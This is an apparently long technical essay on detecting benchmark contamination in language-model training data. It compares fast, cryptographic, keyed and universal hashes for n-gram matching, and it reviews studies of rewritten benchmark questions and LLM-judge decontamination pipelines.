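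Some real software has used shortened digests. *Optimizing a Birthday Attack* describes librsync, a library used by several backup programs, which by default cut its MD4 hashes to 64 bits. MD4 is an older relative of MD5 with known weaknesses, but the attack did not use them. It was a birthday search of about 2³² trials, which would have worked just as well against SHA-256 cut to 64 bits.

A contamination tool could easily repeat librsync's mistake. Decon's index, for example, stores 64-bit hashes. Someone could switch the hash function to SHA-256, keep only the first 64 bits so that the rest of the program still works, and believe they had solved the problem. The change would stop attacks like those on MurmurHash3, but a supplier could still find a match in half an hour.

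Whether 128 bits are enough depends on what the supplier is trying to do. A million machines could find some collision in about five hours, if the attacker could coordinate the search. That would be expensive, but a government could probably manage it. Matching one of the ten million benchmark fingerprints would take the same machines a billion years. So 128 bits of a good cryptographic digest are plenty against a supplier who has to match the benchmark.

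Accidental collisions don't require more than 128 bits either. Khuong compares collisions with hardware faults, citing a study at Facebook in which 0.03% of servers had an uncorrectable memory error each month. At that rate, a week-long scan on one server would have about a 0.007% chance of such an error. The expected number of accidental false matches with 128-bit fingerprints was 3 × 10⁻¹⁹.

The best reason for storing all 256 bits is that this adds only 160 MB for ten million fingerprints, and the developer no longer needs to consider whether anyone could benefit from a collision between two texts they chose.

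### The cost

Cryptographic hashes are slower. vnmakarov puts SHA-1 at 20 to 30 times slower than MUM or CityHash on long inputs. But a contamination check hashes short inputs, one per n-gram. SHA-256 can process up to 55 bytes in one pass through its main routine, and the phrase "a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls" is 35 bytes long.

Khuong measured several functions on inputs of up to 64 bytes, using a 2.5 GHz server processor. The last column converts those times into core-hours for the 10¹³ n-grams of the running case, at 2.8 core-hours per nanosecond:

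| Function | Kind | Time per short input | Hashing the whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| xxh3 (a version of xxHash) | fast public | 8–12 ns | 22–33 core-hours |
| wyhash | fast public | 8–15 ns | 22–42 core-hours |
| SipHash-1-3 | keyed | 18–40 ns | 50–111 core-hours |
| BLAKE3 | cryptographic | at least 66 ns | at least 183 core-hours |

Moving from a typical 10 ns for a fast hash to 66 ns for BLAKE3 would add about 155 core-hours, or less than two and a half hours on a 64-core server. At five cents per core-hour, that is about eight dollars, which is negligible beside the cost of training a model on ten trillion tokens. Smaller corpora take proportionally less time. At 66 ns each, hashing the 60 billion tokens that Gowtham and colleagues checked would take one core a little over an hour.

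These timings are from 2020, and newer processors are faster. In benchmarks that vnmakarov updated in November 2025, an AMD Ryzen 9900X hashed 1.28 billion 64-byte inputs in 3.19 seconds with xxHash3 and 22.59 seconds with SipHash-2-4, a more conservative version of SipHash. That is 2.5 and 17.6 ns per input, or about 7 and 49 core-hours for the corpus. An Apple M4 took 3.0 and 26.5 ns, or about 8 and 74 core-hours. These tests differ from Khuong's in more than the processor, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much hardware has improved, but it suggests that the 2020 figures overstate how long a fast or keyed hash takes now.

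The 2025 comparison leaves out BLAKE3, but 183 core-hours is still a reasonable budget for it if it hasn't sped up. SHA-256's speed varies more from machine to machine. On an older processor, a software implementation can take around 200 ns for a short input, or about 560 core-hours in total, while a processor with built-in SHA instructions needs far less. Even 560 core-hours of work would take a 64-core server less than nine hours.

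Speed is a better objection. Neighbouring 8-grams share seven of their eight words, so a rolling hash can update the previous value by removing the word that leaves the window and adding the one that enters. A cryptographic digest has to hash all eight words again each time. Someone who scans the same corpus repeatedly, perhaps with several values of n, would notice the difference, though the total computation would still be small compared with the computation needed for training.

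Khuong decided that cryptographic hashes were too slow for a different job, a database cache, where a user may be waiting for the answer and a slow hash can cancel out the benefit of caching a short item. Khuong's UMASH produces a 128-bit fingerprint in 9 to 26 ns and has a mathematical bound on the chance that two inputs collide. The bound holds only if whoever writes the inputs has learned nothing about the function's randomly chosen parameters. A contamination check that published its parameters would lose that guarantee.

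Developers can also avoid most of the computation by calculating a digest only when a fast hash finds a match. The index would store a 64-bit fast hash and the full SHA-256 or BLAKE3 digest of each benchmark n-gram, taking about 400 MB for ten million n-grams. Nearly all clean training n-grams would have no match in the index. When an n-gram does match, the program computes its digest and compares all 256 bits, which rules out fast-hash collisions and keeps real copies.

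The two-step arrangement is most useful to someone who has only a list of fingerprints and can't compare the words. vnmakarov suggests something similar for hash tables, which could use a fast hash and switch to a cryptographic one when they detect an attack. In the contamination check, a supplier could force extra work by filling a dataset with collisions in the fast hash, but even computing a BLAKE3 digest for every n-gram in the corpus would take only about 210 core-hours.

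## The case for a secret key

A cryptographic digest protects the check even when the supplier can compute every fingerprint. A developer can also use a hash whose output depends on a secret key, which prevents the supplier from computing the fingerprints. Without the key, the supplier can't tell which texts collide, and so can't run the half-hour search described in the previous section.

*SipHash* (Aumasson and Bernstein, 2012) argues that a function with a secret key doesn't need collision resistance. General-purpose cryptographic hashes do a lot of extra computation to stop attackers who can evaluate the hash themselves, which is unnecessary if attackers don't have the key. The paper is about network messages and hash tables, but its reasoning applies just as well to benchmark fingerprints. Collisions still exist, but a supplier without the key can't deliberately find one.

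The protection has to come from a secret key. *On (not) using “cryptographic hashes” for hash table keys* points out that an attacker can predict the output of any public function, even SHA-256, by running it.

### Pseudorandom functions and SipHash

Cryptographers define unpredictability with a game. An attacker sends texts to a box that returns a 64-bit number for each. The box contains either the keyed function, with a random key, or a table that gives every text its own truly random number. The attacker may choose each text after seeing the earlier numbers, and guesses at the end which one the box contains. The keyed function is a *pseudorandom function* if no feasible attack succeeds noticeably more often than random guessing.

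If a supplier could write clean n-grams that matched the index more often than chance allows, the same method would win the game, because matches would be more common with the keyed function than with the random table. So with a pseudorandom function, each different clean n-gram has essentially the accidental chance of a false match. The running case again gives an average of five false matches, however the supplier chose the text.

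SipHash-2-4, the version that Aumasson and Bernstein recommend for speed, has a 128-bit key and a 64-bit output. It first XORs the two halves of the key with four constants to set up four 64-bit words. It then splits the text into eight-byte blocks, the last of which includes a byte for the length. It XORs each block into the fourth word, mixes all four words for two rounds, and XORs the same block into the first word. After the last block, it flips eight bits of the third word, runs four more rounds, and XORs the four words together to get the hash. Each round consists of four additions, four XORs and six rotations. The phrase "a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls" takes up five blocks, so hashing it takes 14 rounds.

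In MurmurHash3, an attacker can cancel a difference between two inputs with any seed. Aumasson and Bernstein, who designed SipHash, looked for predictable differences in it in a preliminary analysis and found statistical biases after three rounds but none after four or more. An attack on the output of SipHash-2-4 would have to follow a difference through at least six rounds. Nobody has proved that SipHash is a pseudorandom function, so confidence in it, as with SHA-256, is based on the failure of attempts to break it.

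Aumasson and Bernstein also remark that SipHash is "not meant to be, and (obviously) is not, collision-resistant". Its output has only 64 bits, so anyone with the key can find a collision within seconds. This doesn't matter as long as the supplier doesn't have the key.

### Universal hashing

If the supplier has to hand over the data before the developer picks the key, a simpler kind of hash is enough, and its guarantee needs no unproven assumption. *High Speed Hashing for Integers and Strings* (Thorup, 2015) defines this kind of hash, called *universal*, following Carter and Wegman. A hash with m possible values and a randomly drawn key is universal if any two different inputs, fixed independently of the key, collide with probability at most 1/m. Hashes with a slightly higher limit are "almost universal".

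The probability comes from the draw of the key, so the limit holds however the supplier chose the text, even if the supplier has unlimited computing power.

A polynomial hash is a good example because the proof is short. Let p be the prime number 2⁶¹ − 1 and let the key k be a random number below p. The program starts from zero. For each token it adds the token's number to the running value and multiplies by k, keeping only the remainder after division by p. For 13 tokens numbered x₁ to x₁₃, the result is

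x₁k¹³ + x₂k¹² + … + x₁₃k (mod p)

If two different 13-grams collide, the key k must be a root of the difference between their polynomials. This difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 13, so it has at most 13 roots modulo the prime p. So at most 13 of the p possible keys make this pair collide.

For example, suppose p = 101 and two n-grams have the token numbers (7, 20) and (9, 14). Their hashes are 7k² + 20k and 9k² + 14k, which differ by 2k(k − 3), so they collide if k is 0 or 3 and for none of the other 99 keys. A supplier who knew that k was 3 could use this pair, but one who had to choose the text before k was chosen would have a 2 in 101 chance of a collision.

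With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the probability that two different 13-grams falsely match is at most about 13/2⁶¹, or 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁸. The running case has 10²⁰ pairs, so even the worst possible text would produce at most about 560 false matches on average. Ordinary text would probably produce about 43, the number expected from any good 61-bit hash.

The supplier can't raise the limit on the expected number of false matches, but can make the actual number vary more. A delivery that repeats one phrase ten trillion times would produce either no false matches or ten trillion, and the chance of ten trillion is at most 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹.

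Hashing each n-gram twice with independent keys squares the upper limit on the collision probability for each pair. The expected number of false matches falls to at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the two hashes together take 122 bits.

The polynomial hash also avoids a drawback of cryptographic digests, which have to process all the words again whenever the window moves. To move one token along, the program subtracts x₁k¹³ from the old value, adds the new token's number and multiplies by k. Lemire and Kaser (2007), in *Recursive n-gram hashing is pairwise independent, at best*, prove that rolling hashes like this can never make the values of three or more n-grams fully independent. This doesn't affect the ceiling, which only concerns pairs.

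Two published functions offer similar guarantees for text stored as bytes. orlp (2023), in *PolymurHash*, gives a limit of n × 2⁻⁶⁰·² for inputs of up to n bytes. For UMASH, Khuong now gives a limit of ⌈s/4096⌉ × 2⁻⁵⁵ for inputs of up to s bytes, where the brackets mean rounding up, so any n-gram shorter than 4,096 bytes gets 2⁻⁵⁵. The limit for UMASH's 128-bit fingerprint is 2⁻⁸³ for anything up to 64 megabytes. These figures are weaker than the 2⁻⁵⁶ and 2⁻¹¹² that Khuong announced for short inputs in 2020, but the longer fingerprint is still ample:

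| Function | Limit for one pair | Most false matches to expect in 10²⁰ comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, 13 tokens, one key | 13/2⁶¹ | 560 |
| Polynomial, 13 tokens, two keys | (13/2⁶¹)² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| PolymurHash, 35 bytes | 35 × 2⁻⁶⁰·² | 2,600 |
| UMASH, 64 bits | 2⁻⁵⁵ | 2,800 |
| UMASH, 128 bits | 2⁻⁸³ | 0.00001 |

All of these limits depend on the text being independent of the key. The simplest way to ensure this is for the developer to draw the key from the operating system's random-number generator only after receiving the files and recording their SHA-256 digest, which makes any later change detectable. Web pages also meet this condition if they were written before the developer drew the key for the scan. A supplier who sends data continuously can send it in batches, and the developer can draw a new key after each batch arrives. An older key also works if it has stayed secret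 and the supplier has learned nothing about it.

### When a secret seed does not help

Many fast hashes accept a seed, and it's tempting to treat a secret seed as a key. MurmurHash3 shows the danger, and polynomial hashes can have the same problem if the programmer chooses the wrong modulus. Working modulo 2⁶⁴ is attractive because 64-bit processors discard the overflow automatically. But someone can then write two strings that collide for every odd value of the secret base b. (An even base is worse, because high powers of it are multiples of 2⁶⁴, so some tokens have no effect on the hash.)

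Zlobober, a competitive programmer, used the Thue–Morse sequence to do this. It starts with A, and each step appends a copy of the string so far with A and B swapped:

A, AB, ABBA, ABBABAAB, …

After ten steps the string has 1,024 letters. Call it S, and let S′ be the same string with every A and B swapped. At each position the two strings differ by the same amount, but the sign of the difference follows the Thue–Morse pattern. For the four-letter string, apart from a constant factor, the difference between the hashes is

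1 − b − b² + b³ = (1 − b)(1 − b²)

Doubling the string adds another factor, because the second half has the opposite signs and higher powers of b. For 1,024 letters, the difference is therefore a multiple of

(b − 1)(b² − 1)(b⁴ − 1) … (b⁵¹² − 1)

This product has ten factors, the terms b^(2^i) − 1 for i from 0 to 9. If b is odd, b − 1 is divisible by 2. The square of any odd number is one more than a multiple of 8, so b² − 1 is divisible by 2³. Each later factor is the previous one times an even number, since b⁴ − 1 = (b² − 1)(b² + 1) and so on. The remaining factors are therefore divisible by at least 2⁴, 2⁵, and so on up to 2¹¹. Adding the exponents gives

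1 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 + 11 = 64

The difference is a multiple of 2⁶⁴, so S and S′ have the same hash for every odd b. Zlobober states the result for 1,024 letters but uses a looser count of the powers of two, which proves it only for 4,096 letters or more.

The collision works in practice. Zlobober ran a contest winner's program on a Thue–Morse string of 2,048 letters, and it returned 8 instead of the correct 6. On a string of about a million letters, it returned 2,055 instead of 11.

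A supplier could adapt the trick to a benchmark passage of at least 1,024 tokens by replacing each token with the one just before or just after it in the vocabulary, following the Thue–Morse pattern. The passage's hash would stay the same for every odd base, but the text would become gibberish. An 8-gram or 13-gram is far too short for this construction, so the trick threatens a check that hashes whole passages much more than one that hashes n-grams.

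Short n-grams do lose some protection against collisions, though. Lemire and Kaser studied a variant in which the base is fixed at 37 and every symbol gets a secret random number, and they proved that it isn't universal. For example, the hashes of the eight-token Thue–Morse patterns ABBABAAB and BAABABBA differ by a multiple of 36 × 1,368 × 1,874,160, which is divisible by 2⁹. The two n-grams therefore collide with probability 2⁻⁵⁵, 512 times what a universal 64-bit hash would allow. Most developers could accept that, but other patterns may collide more often.

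A prime modulus avoids the problem. *Analysis of polynomial hashing* (purplesyringa, 2022) explains that two different strings of n characters can then collide for at most n − 1 bases. With the modulus 2⁶¹ − 1 and a randomly chosen base, the two 1,024-letter Thue–Morse strings collide with probability at most 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Some seeded functions have no such universal collisions but reveal the secret too easily. Python introduced randomised hashing in 2012 as a defence against chosen inputs, and Aumasson and Bernstein recovered its 128-bit key from two outputs. The documentation for Foldhash, a newer fast hash, warns that a student of cryptography could easily work out its secrets from the hash values. It claims only "minimal" resistance to attack, which is reasonable for the hash's purpose.

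### What a supplier can learn from rejected documents

The supplier may never see a fingerprint but will often learn which documents the developer rejected. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) studies a similar leak. In its example, a mail service uses a Bloom filter to store the addresses it trusts. A spammer sends messages to a personal account from many addresses, sees which ones get through, and uses the results to find many more addresses that the filter wrongly accepts.

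Naor and Yogev prove that a filter can save memory and still withstand every feasible attack of this kind only if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. To protect the filter, the program first passes each item through a pseudorandom permutation (a reversible scrambling set by a key). This adds one operation per lookup and needs extra memory only for the key.

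With the polynomial hash, a supplier who learned that just one known pair of 13-grams collided could compute the roots of the difference between their polynomials and narrow the key to at most 13 candidates. In the small example, someone who knew that (7, 20) and (9, 14) collided would know that k was 0 or 3. PolymurHash adds non-linear mixing and a second secret to make this harder, but orlp says it isn't secure if attackers can see hash values.

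A contamination check would leak much less about the key. A document's rejection reveals something about the key only if a false match caused it, because real copies match under every key. False matches are rare, and the supplier wouldn't know which n-gram had matched which benchmark item. With 1,000 n-grams in the document and 10⁷ in the index, there would be 10¹⁰ possible pairs, each consistent with up to 13 keys. A second such rejection might be enough to identify the key, but only a very large delivery is likely to produce even one.

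Comparing the text before rejecting anything removes this leak, because the decision then depends only on the words. The supplier might still learn a little from how long the check took. A developer who can't compare the text should use a pseudorandom function or give each delivery its own key, preferably both.

A pseudorandom function alone isn't enough, because a supplier can reuse false matches it has already found. Aumasson and Bernstein note that an attacker who can't predict new hash values can still exploit known ones. A clean phrase that once caused a false match will cause one again in every later delivery checked with the same key. Under a new key, it is no more likely to do so than any other clean phrase.

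A secret key also can't stop a supplier from submitting copies with a few words changed and learning from the rejections how many changes get a copy past the threshold.

### If the key leaks

If the SipHash key leaks before the supplier writes the data, SipHash becomes a public 64-bit hash, and the supplier can attack it with the same half-hour search that works on a shortened SHA-256 digest. The polynomial hash would be even easier to attack because it is a simple sum. The supplier could list 1.5 billion possible first halves of an n-gram and 1.5 billion second halves, then look for a pair that adds up to the required value. The two lists give about 2⁶¹ pairs, so one should work, and a large server could probably find it in minutes.

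Drawing the key after delivery solves most of this problem, because a later leak can't change text the supplier has already handed over. A developer who must keep one key for a long time could use a keyed cryptographic hash with a 256-bit output, such as HMAC-SHA-256 or the keyed mode of BLAKE3. If the key leaked, finding collisions would still be infeasible. These hashes are slower than SipHash, but the extra computing time is small.

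### A new key for each delivery

Every new key requires a new index, but the index is quick to build because it covers the benchmark rather than the corpus. Hashing ten million n-grams at 40 nanoseconds each takes 0.4 seconds, so using a new key for each of a thousand deliveries would require less than seven minutes of hashing in total. Changing the key doesn't add a scan, since the developer has to scan each delivery once anyway.

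Storing the keys is also easy, since a thousand independent 128-bit keys take up only 16 kilobytes. A developer could instead store one secret and derive each delivery's key from it. According to Khuong, UMASH can derive its parameters from a 32-byte secret and a 64-bit number, which could be the delivery's number. Independent keys are safer, though, because a leak of the single secret would expose the keys of all future deliveries.

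Fresh keys are less convenient for a developer who stores the corpus's fingerprints to check new benchmarks later. The same sentence has different fingerprints in different deliveries, so the developer must keep every old key and hash each new benchmark under each one. The fingerprints also can't reveal duplicates between deliveries, so finding those would require a separate hash.

### Letting outsiders repeat the check

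Outsiders can't reproduce fingerprints made with a secret key, which is a fair objection to using one if a developer publishes only a list of fingerprints or a count of matches. The objection matters less when outsiders have both the training data and the benchmark. Real copies match under any key, so an outsider who uses the same normalisation, n-gram length and threshold can choose a new key and find the same copies, although the false matches would change.

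After the scan, the developer can publish the key and the recorded digest of the delivery so that others can reproduce the exact result. The developer must then never reuse the key. Anyone could also use it to test guesses against the published fingerprints, which is a drawback if the benchmark is private.

A supplier might suspect that the developer tried many keys until a clean document produced a false match, perhaps as an excuse not to pay. If both sides can see the benchmark, comparing the text would show whether the match is real. Otherwise, they could agree to derive the key from a public lottery draw held after the delivery. Neither side could then choose the key, and anyone could repeat the calculation.

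## The case that rewriting matters more than the choice of hash

A fast hash, a full-length digest and a keyed hash all find the same copies, because each matches only text that is identical after normalisation. A reworded benchmark question gets past all of them without anyone having to find a collision. If rewritten questions are common in training data and raise scores much as copies do, detecting them matters more than choosing between xxHash and SHA-256. The evidence for both conditions is decent, though weaker in places than the headline figures suggest.

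### How many n-grams survive an edit

A question of 40 words has 40 − 8 + 1 = 33 8-grams. A word near the middle belongs to eight of them, so changing that one word leaves 25. (Changing the very first or last word removes only one.) The next table shows what is left when someone places the changes where they do the most damage:

| Words changed | 8-grams left, of 33 | 13-grams left, of 28 |
|---|---|---|
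| 1 | 25 | 15 |
| 2 | 17 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

A check that removes a document when it contains at least half of an item's 8-grams would still catch the question after two changes, which leave 17 of its 33 8-grams intact, but not after three. A check that needs only one shared 13-gram would also miss the question after three changes. In general, a question of L words loses all its n-grams after L/n (rounded down) well-placed changes.

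Real edits can do this by accident. If someone replaces "rolls" with "buns" throughout the question about the baker, the answer is still 27, but all eleven of the question's 8-grams disappear because every run of eight words in it includes "rolls".

Shorter n-grams survive more edits but match more ordinary prose. Decon can find a copy with a few changed words, but not a full paraphrase or a translation.

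### Rewritten questions raise scores too

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They asked a strong language model to reword each test question, ran a contamination check on the result, and asked for another rewording if the check still flagged it. A check for shared 10-grams misses one reworded example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day" become ducks that "produce 16 eggs each day" and the rest of the problem changes just as mildly.

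They then trained small models on the reworded tests. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU. A programming model of the same size rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%. The same Llama 2 model also reached 80.9% on MMLU after training on the test's questions and answer options translated into Chinese.

The models were trained very heavily on the reworded tests. For MMLU, they went through the reworded test 16 times, whereas a pretraining corpus might contain a few rewritten questions among billions of documents. The experiment shows that a model can learn a test's answers from text that shares no long n-grams with it, but not how much this happens in practice.

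Yang and colleagues also searched real datasets for rewritten questions. Samples of two pretraining corpora overlapped with 8–18% of HumanEval, and CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises generated by GPT-3.5, overlapped with 12.8%. The overlap in CodeAlpaca was presumably unintentional, since a model that has seen a benchmark can easily produce something close to it when asked for exercises. Dekoninck and colleagues (2024) found that people can also evade contamination detection deliberately.

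### The search of the Olmo 3 data

Spiesberger and colleagues ran a much larger search for *semantic duplicates*, training examples that differ from a test item in wording but teach a model enough to solve it. For example, one MBPP task asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The Olmo 3 data contained a function that does this by a different method, with different variable names.

They began by converting text into embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. They embedded 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the post-training data for its instruction-following version, about 260 GB of text. For each test item, they ranked the passages in each of five datasets by how similar their embeddings were to the item's. From the most similar 0.1%, they took either the top 100 or a random 100, and a language model judged whether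 each was a duplicate. A stronger model checked the passages judged to be duplicates.

The judge was reasonably accurate on 190 pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the exact or equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. It did worse when one problem contained the other, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems.

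Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate among its top 100 matches, and so did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. The researchers call these figures lower bounds because they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and stopped at 100 matches. Checking only the closest match would have given 28.4% for CodeForces.

They also tested whether published decontamination methods would have removed the duplicate pairs they had found:

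| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 13-grams, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Shared 50-character strings, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The table probably understates how well exact matching works. Olmo 3's developers had filtered their data before the search, which probably removed many of the pairs that an n-gram check could find. But many duplicates remained, and no choice of hash would have changed any of these percentages.

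A more serious doubt is whether all these duplicates count as contamination. MBPP problems are simple enough for a beginner, and any large collection of code will include functions that flatten lists, even if their programmers had never heard of MBPP. The judge also accepted examples that state a more general task or supply the main idea of a solution. Removing all such examples would remove a lot of ordinary programming material. The 100% figure seems to reflect how common MBPP's tasks are as much as it reflects leakage. CodeForces problems are more distinctive, so its 76% is perhaps more worrying, although easier problems were more likely to have duplicates there too.

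Spiesberger and colleagues also found that one of the post-training datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles on which Olmo 3's developers report a score. The developers have since fixed the error. It is unclear how the copies got through, but the hash can't have been responsible, since they were verbatim. Perhaps nobody ran the check on that dataset, or the benchmark was missing from the index.

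Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% in the training stage that used the dataset. The researchers think the copies probably caused the increase. They may be right, but the score had already risen by 10.4 points in the previous stage, where they found no duplicates, so ordinary improvement could explain some of the later rise.

### What the duplicates do to scores

To measure the effect of duplicates directly, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on both. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the training examples. The third benchmark, MuSR, consists of long murder mysteries built from a logical skeleton, so the researchers could generate a new story with the same solution. Each cell below gives accuracy on the half that had duplicates in the training data, then on the other half. A range covers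 several ways of rewriting:

| Benchmark | Before training | After exact copies | After rewritten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9%, 87.3% | 85.7–87.5%, 86.0–87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4%, 43.4% | 28.0–39.2%, 28.4–36.8% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0%, 48.8% | 55.1%, 53.6% |

On MuSR, rewriting made almost no difference, and the model improved just as much on mysteries with no duplicate in its training data. It had evidently learned to solve this type of puzzle rather than memorized particular answers. Training on passages that only resembled MuSR items had little effect. On ZebraLogic, rewritten puzzles barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered the score by more than eight points. The claim that rewritten text is as harmful as copied text therefore doesn't hold for every benchmark.

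The gain on the other half matters to anyone who estimates contamination by comparing scores on flagged and clean questions, as Singh and colleagues did. If duplicates of some questions raise the score on all the questions, the two groups will have similar scores even though both are inflated.

The researchers call this improvement *shallow generalization* when it doesn't carry over to related benchmarks. Their evidence that it doesn't carry over is weaker. After training on MuSR duplicates, the model did no better on another set of detective puzzles, but it was scoring 28% there, where guessing gives about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard to reveal any improvement. Training on rewritten MBPP solutions raised its HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like real progress in programming.

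A second experiment used a smaller dose. For MBPP, 40% of the sampled matches from the most similar 0.1% of the data were semantic duplicates. This implies that about 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 in 10,000 training examples, duplicate any given item. The researchers took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with rewritten MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 items. After ten passes through the data, three models scored higher than versions trained on the clean set:

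| Model | Gain on items with duplicates | Gain on other MuSR items |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3, 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

Part of Olmo 3's 11.4-point gain came from the clean version getting worse, falling from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The duplication rate is also less natural than the description suggests, because it comes from MBPP, whose tasks are widely duplicated, while the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Adding duplicates of all 125 items at once made them 5% of the training data. At the same rate, duplicates of MBPP's 257 test tasks would make up about 10% of the data, unless many examples duplicate several tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewritten items can inflate a score when they form a sizeable part of post-training, but a poor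 guide to how much they have inflated any published score.

### Adding a model that judges meaning

The K2 Team acknowledges in *K2-Horizon* that its 8-gram check will not find paraphrased or translated items. Some developers have added a second check that compares meanings. Yang and colleagues proposed the basic method in 2023. It uses embeddings to shortlist the training examples most similar to a test item, then has a strong language model compare each one with the item.

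NVIDIA describes a fuller version in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. The program reduces each post-training sample to its problem statement and removes text that recurs across the dataset. It then computes two scores for the sample against every benchmark question. One is the share of the question's 8-grams and 13-grams that appear in the sample. The other is the highest embedding similarity between any 512-byte stretch of the sample and any 512-byte stretch of the question.

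For each question, the program shortlists the 20 samples with the best combined scores and the top two on each score alone. It sends pairs that are similar enough to Claude Opus 4.6, which classifies the sample as a copy, a paraphrase, a problem that gives away the answer, a problem with the same method but different details, or harmless. Claude also rates the unfair advantage from 0 to 4, and the program removes samples with a contaminating label and a rating of 3 or 4.

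The 20,671 samples it removed matched 1,808 benchmark questions. Over two thirds of these questions (1,254) came from MMLU-Pro. Eight of the 30 benchmarks, mostly recent ones, had no matches. The judge rated only about 3% of the pairs it was given as severe, so the shortlist by itself would have been a very poor filter.

An n-gram check would miss some of the removed samples. Several problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 appeared in Chinese, and some of these asked for a slightly different quantity, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator instead of the fraction. Other samples had a benchmark answer as an intermediate step in a longer problem.

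NVIDIA tested the method on more than 10,000 altered questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which sets tasks at a computer's command line, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. Matching n-grams alone found 26.3% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions, embeddings alone found 61.2%, and the judge alone found 87.5%. The judge wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unrelated questions. The share found by at least one of the three depended heavily on the alteration:

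| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (verbatim copy) | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| More general version of the problem | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Randomly deleted words | 67.1% | 55.3% |

Some of the misses are excusable, because the most heavily altered texts no longer identify the original question. But in practice the judge checks only shortlisted pairs, so if a question has many paraphrases, those outside the shortlist stay in the training data.

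The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a cybersecurity model, describes a similar process of exact matching followed by an embedding search. In one comparison, embeddings flagged 33.2% of the CM-500 benchmark, and adding a language model cut this to 2.2%. Like NVIDIA's 3%, this suggests that embeddings are useful for finding candidates but not for deciding what to remove.

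### Searching for near matches, and checking before translation

A less drastic option is to search for strings of words that nearly match. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a research tool that does this with a suffix array, the sorted index described earlier for exact search. The tool also stores a vector for each word, so "silver" counts as close to "gold". Given a phrase, it builds up similar phrases one word at a time and drops any beginning that doesn't occur in the corpus, which keeps the number of variants from growing too large. It can also allow for an extra or missing word. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of its test searches took less than 0.3 seconds, although the index took up 21.6 terabytes.

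On seven benchmarks, exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and the soft search added 36. Yoneda and colleagues read all 36 and judged 29 to be real matches. In 11 of these, the corpus had the same problem with different numbers. For example, one benchmark question gives the sum and difference of two numbers as 25 and 11 and asks for the larger number. The corpus had a version with 139 and 19, followed by the solution.

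An increase of 29 on 338 is about 9%, much smaller than the results for MBPP and CodeForces. The two searches covered different corpora and mostly different benchmarks, but the main reason for the gap is probably that they looked for different kinds of match. The soft search finds text that is nearly the same word for word, and can't match "U.S." with "United States". Some of its 29 finds differed from the original only by added commas, which ordinary normalisation would have removed. So lightly edited copies may be fairly rare, while equivalent problems in different words are common.

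Translation needs separate treatment because developers now translate training data in bulk. For *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 155 million English web documents into 36 languages, using two or three systems for some languages. A benchmark question in one of those documents could appear in as many as 57 translated versions, none of which would match the English n-grams. One check of the English text before translation would cover all of them.

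Idahl and colleagues did this only as an experiment, training models with and without n-gram decontamination of the English source. They concluded that contamination did not explain why their translated data gave better scores than text originally written in the target languages. They considered the risk low and released the corpus without decontaminating it. But each translation carries the identifier of its source document, so a developer using the corpus could still check the English originals and drop the translations of any that match a benchmark.

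### What exact matching still offers

Exact matching is cheap enough to run on a whole training corpus. Hashing every n-gram in ten trillion tokens, or about 40 terabytes of text, with BLAKE3 would cost about nine dollars. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 GPUs, or 384 GPU-hours, to embed their 260 GB of text. At that rate, embedding the full 40 terabytes would take about 59,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $118,000 at two dollars per GPU-hour. A large developer could afford this, but a university group probably couldn't. A smaller embedding model would reduce the bill, and NVIDIA's has 0.6 billion parameters compared with the eight billion in the model Spiesberger and colleagues used. NVIDIA describes using its method only on post-training data, where there is far less text and, as Bordt and colleagues' results suggest, contamination is more likely to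 last.

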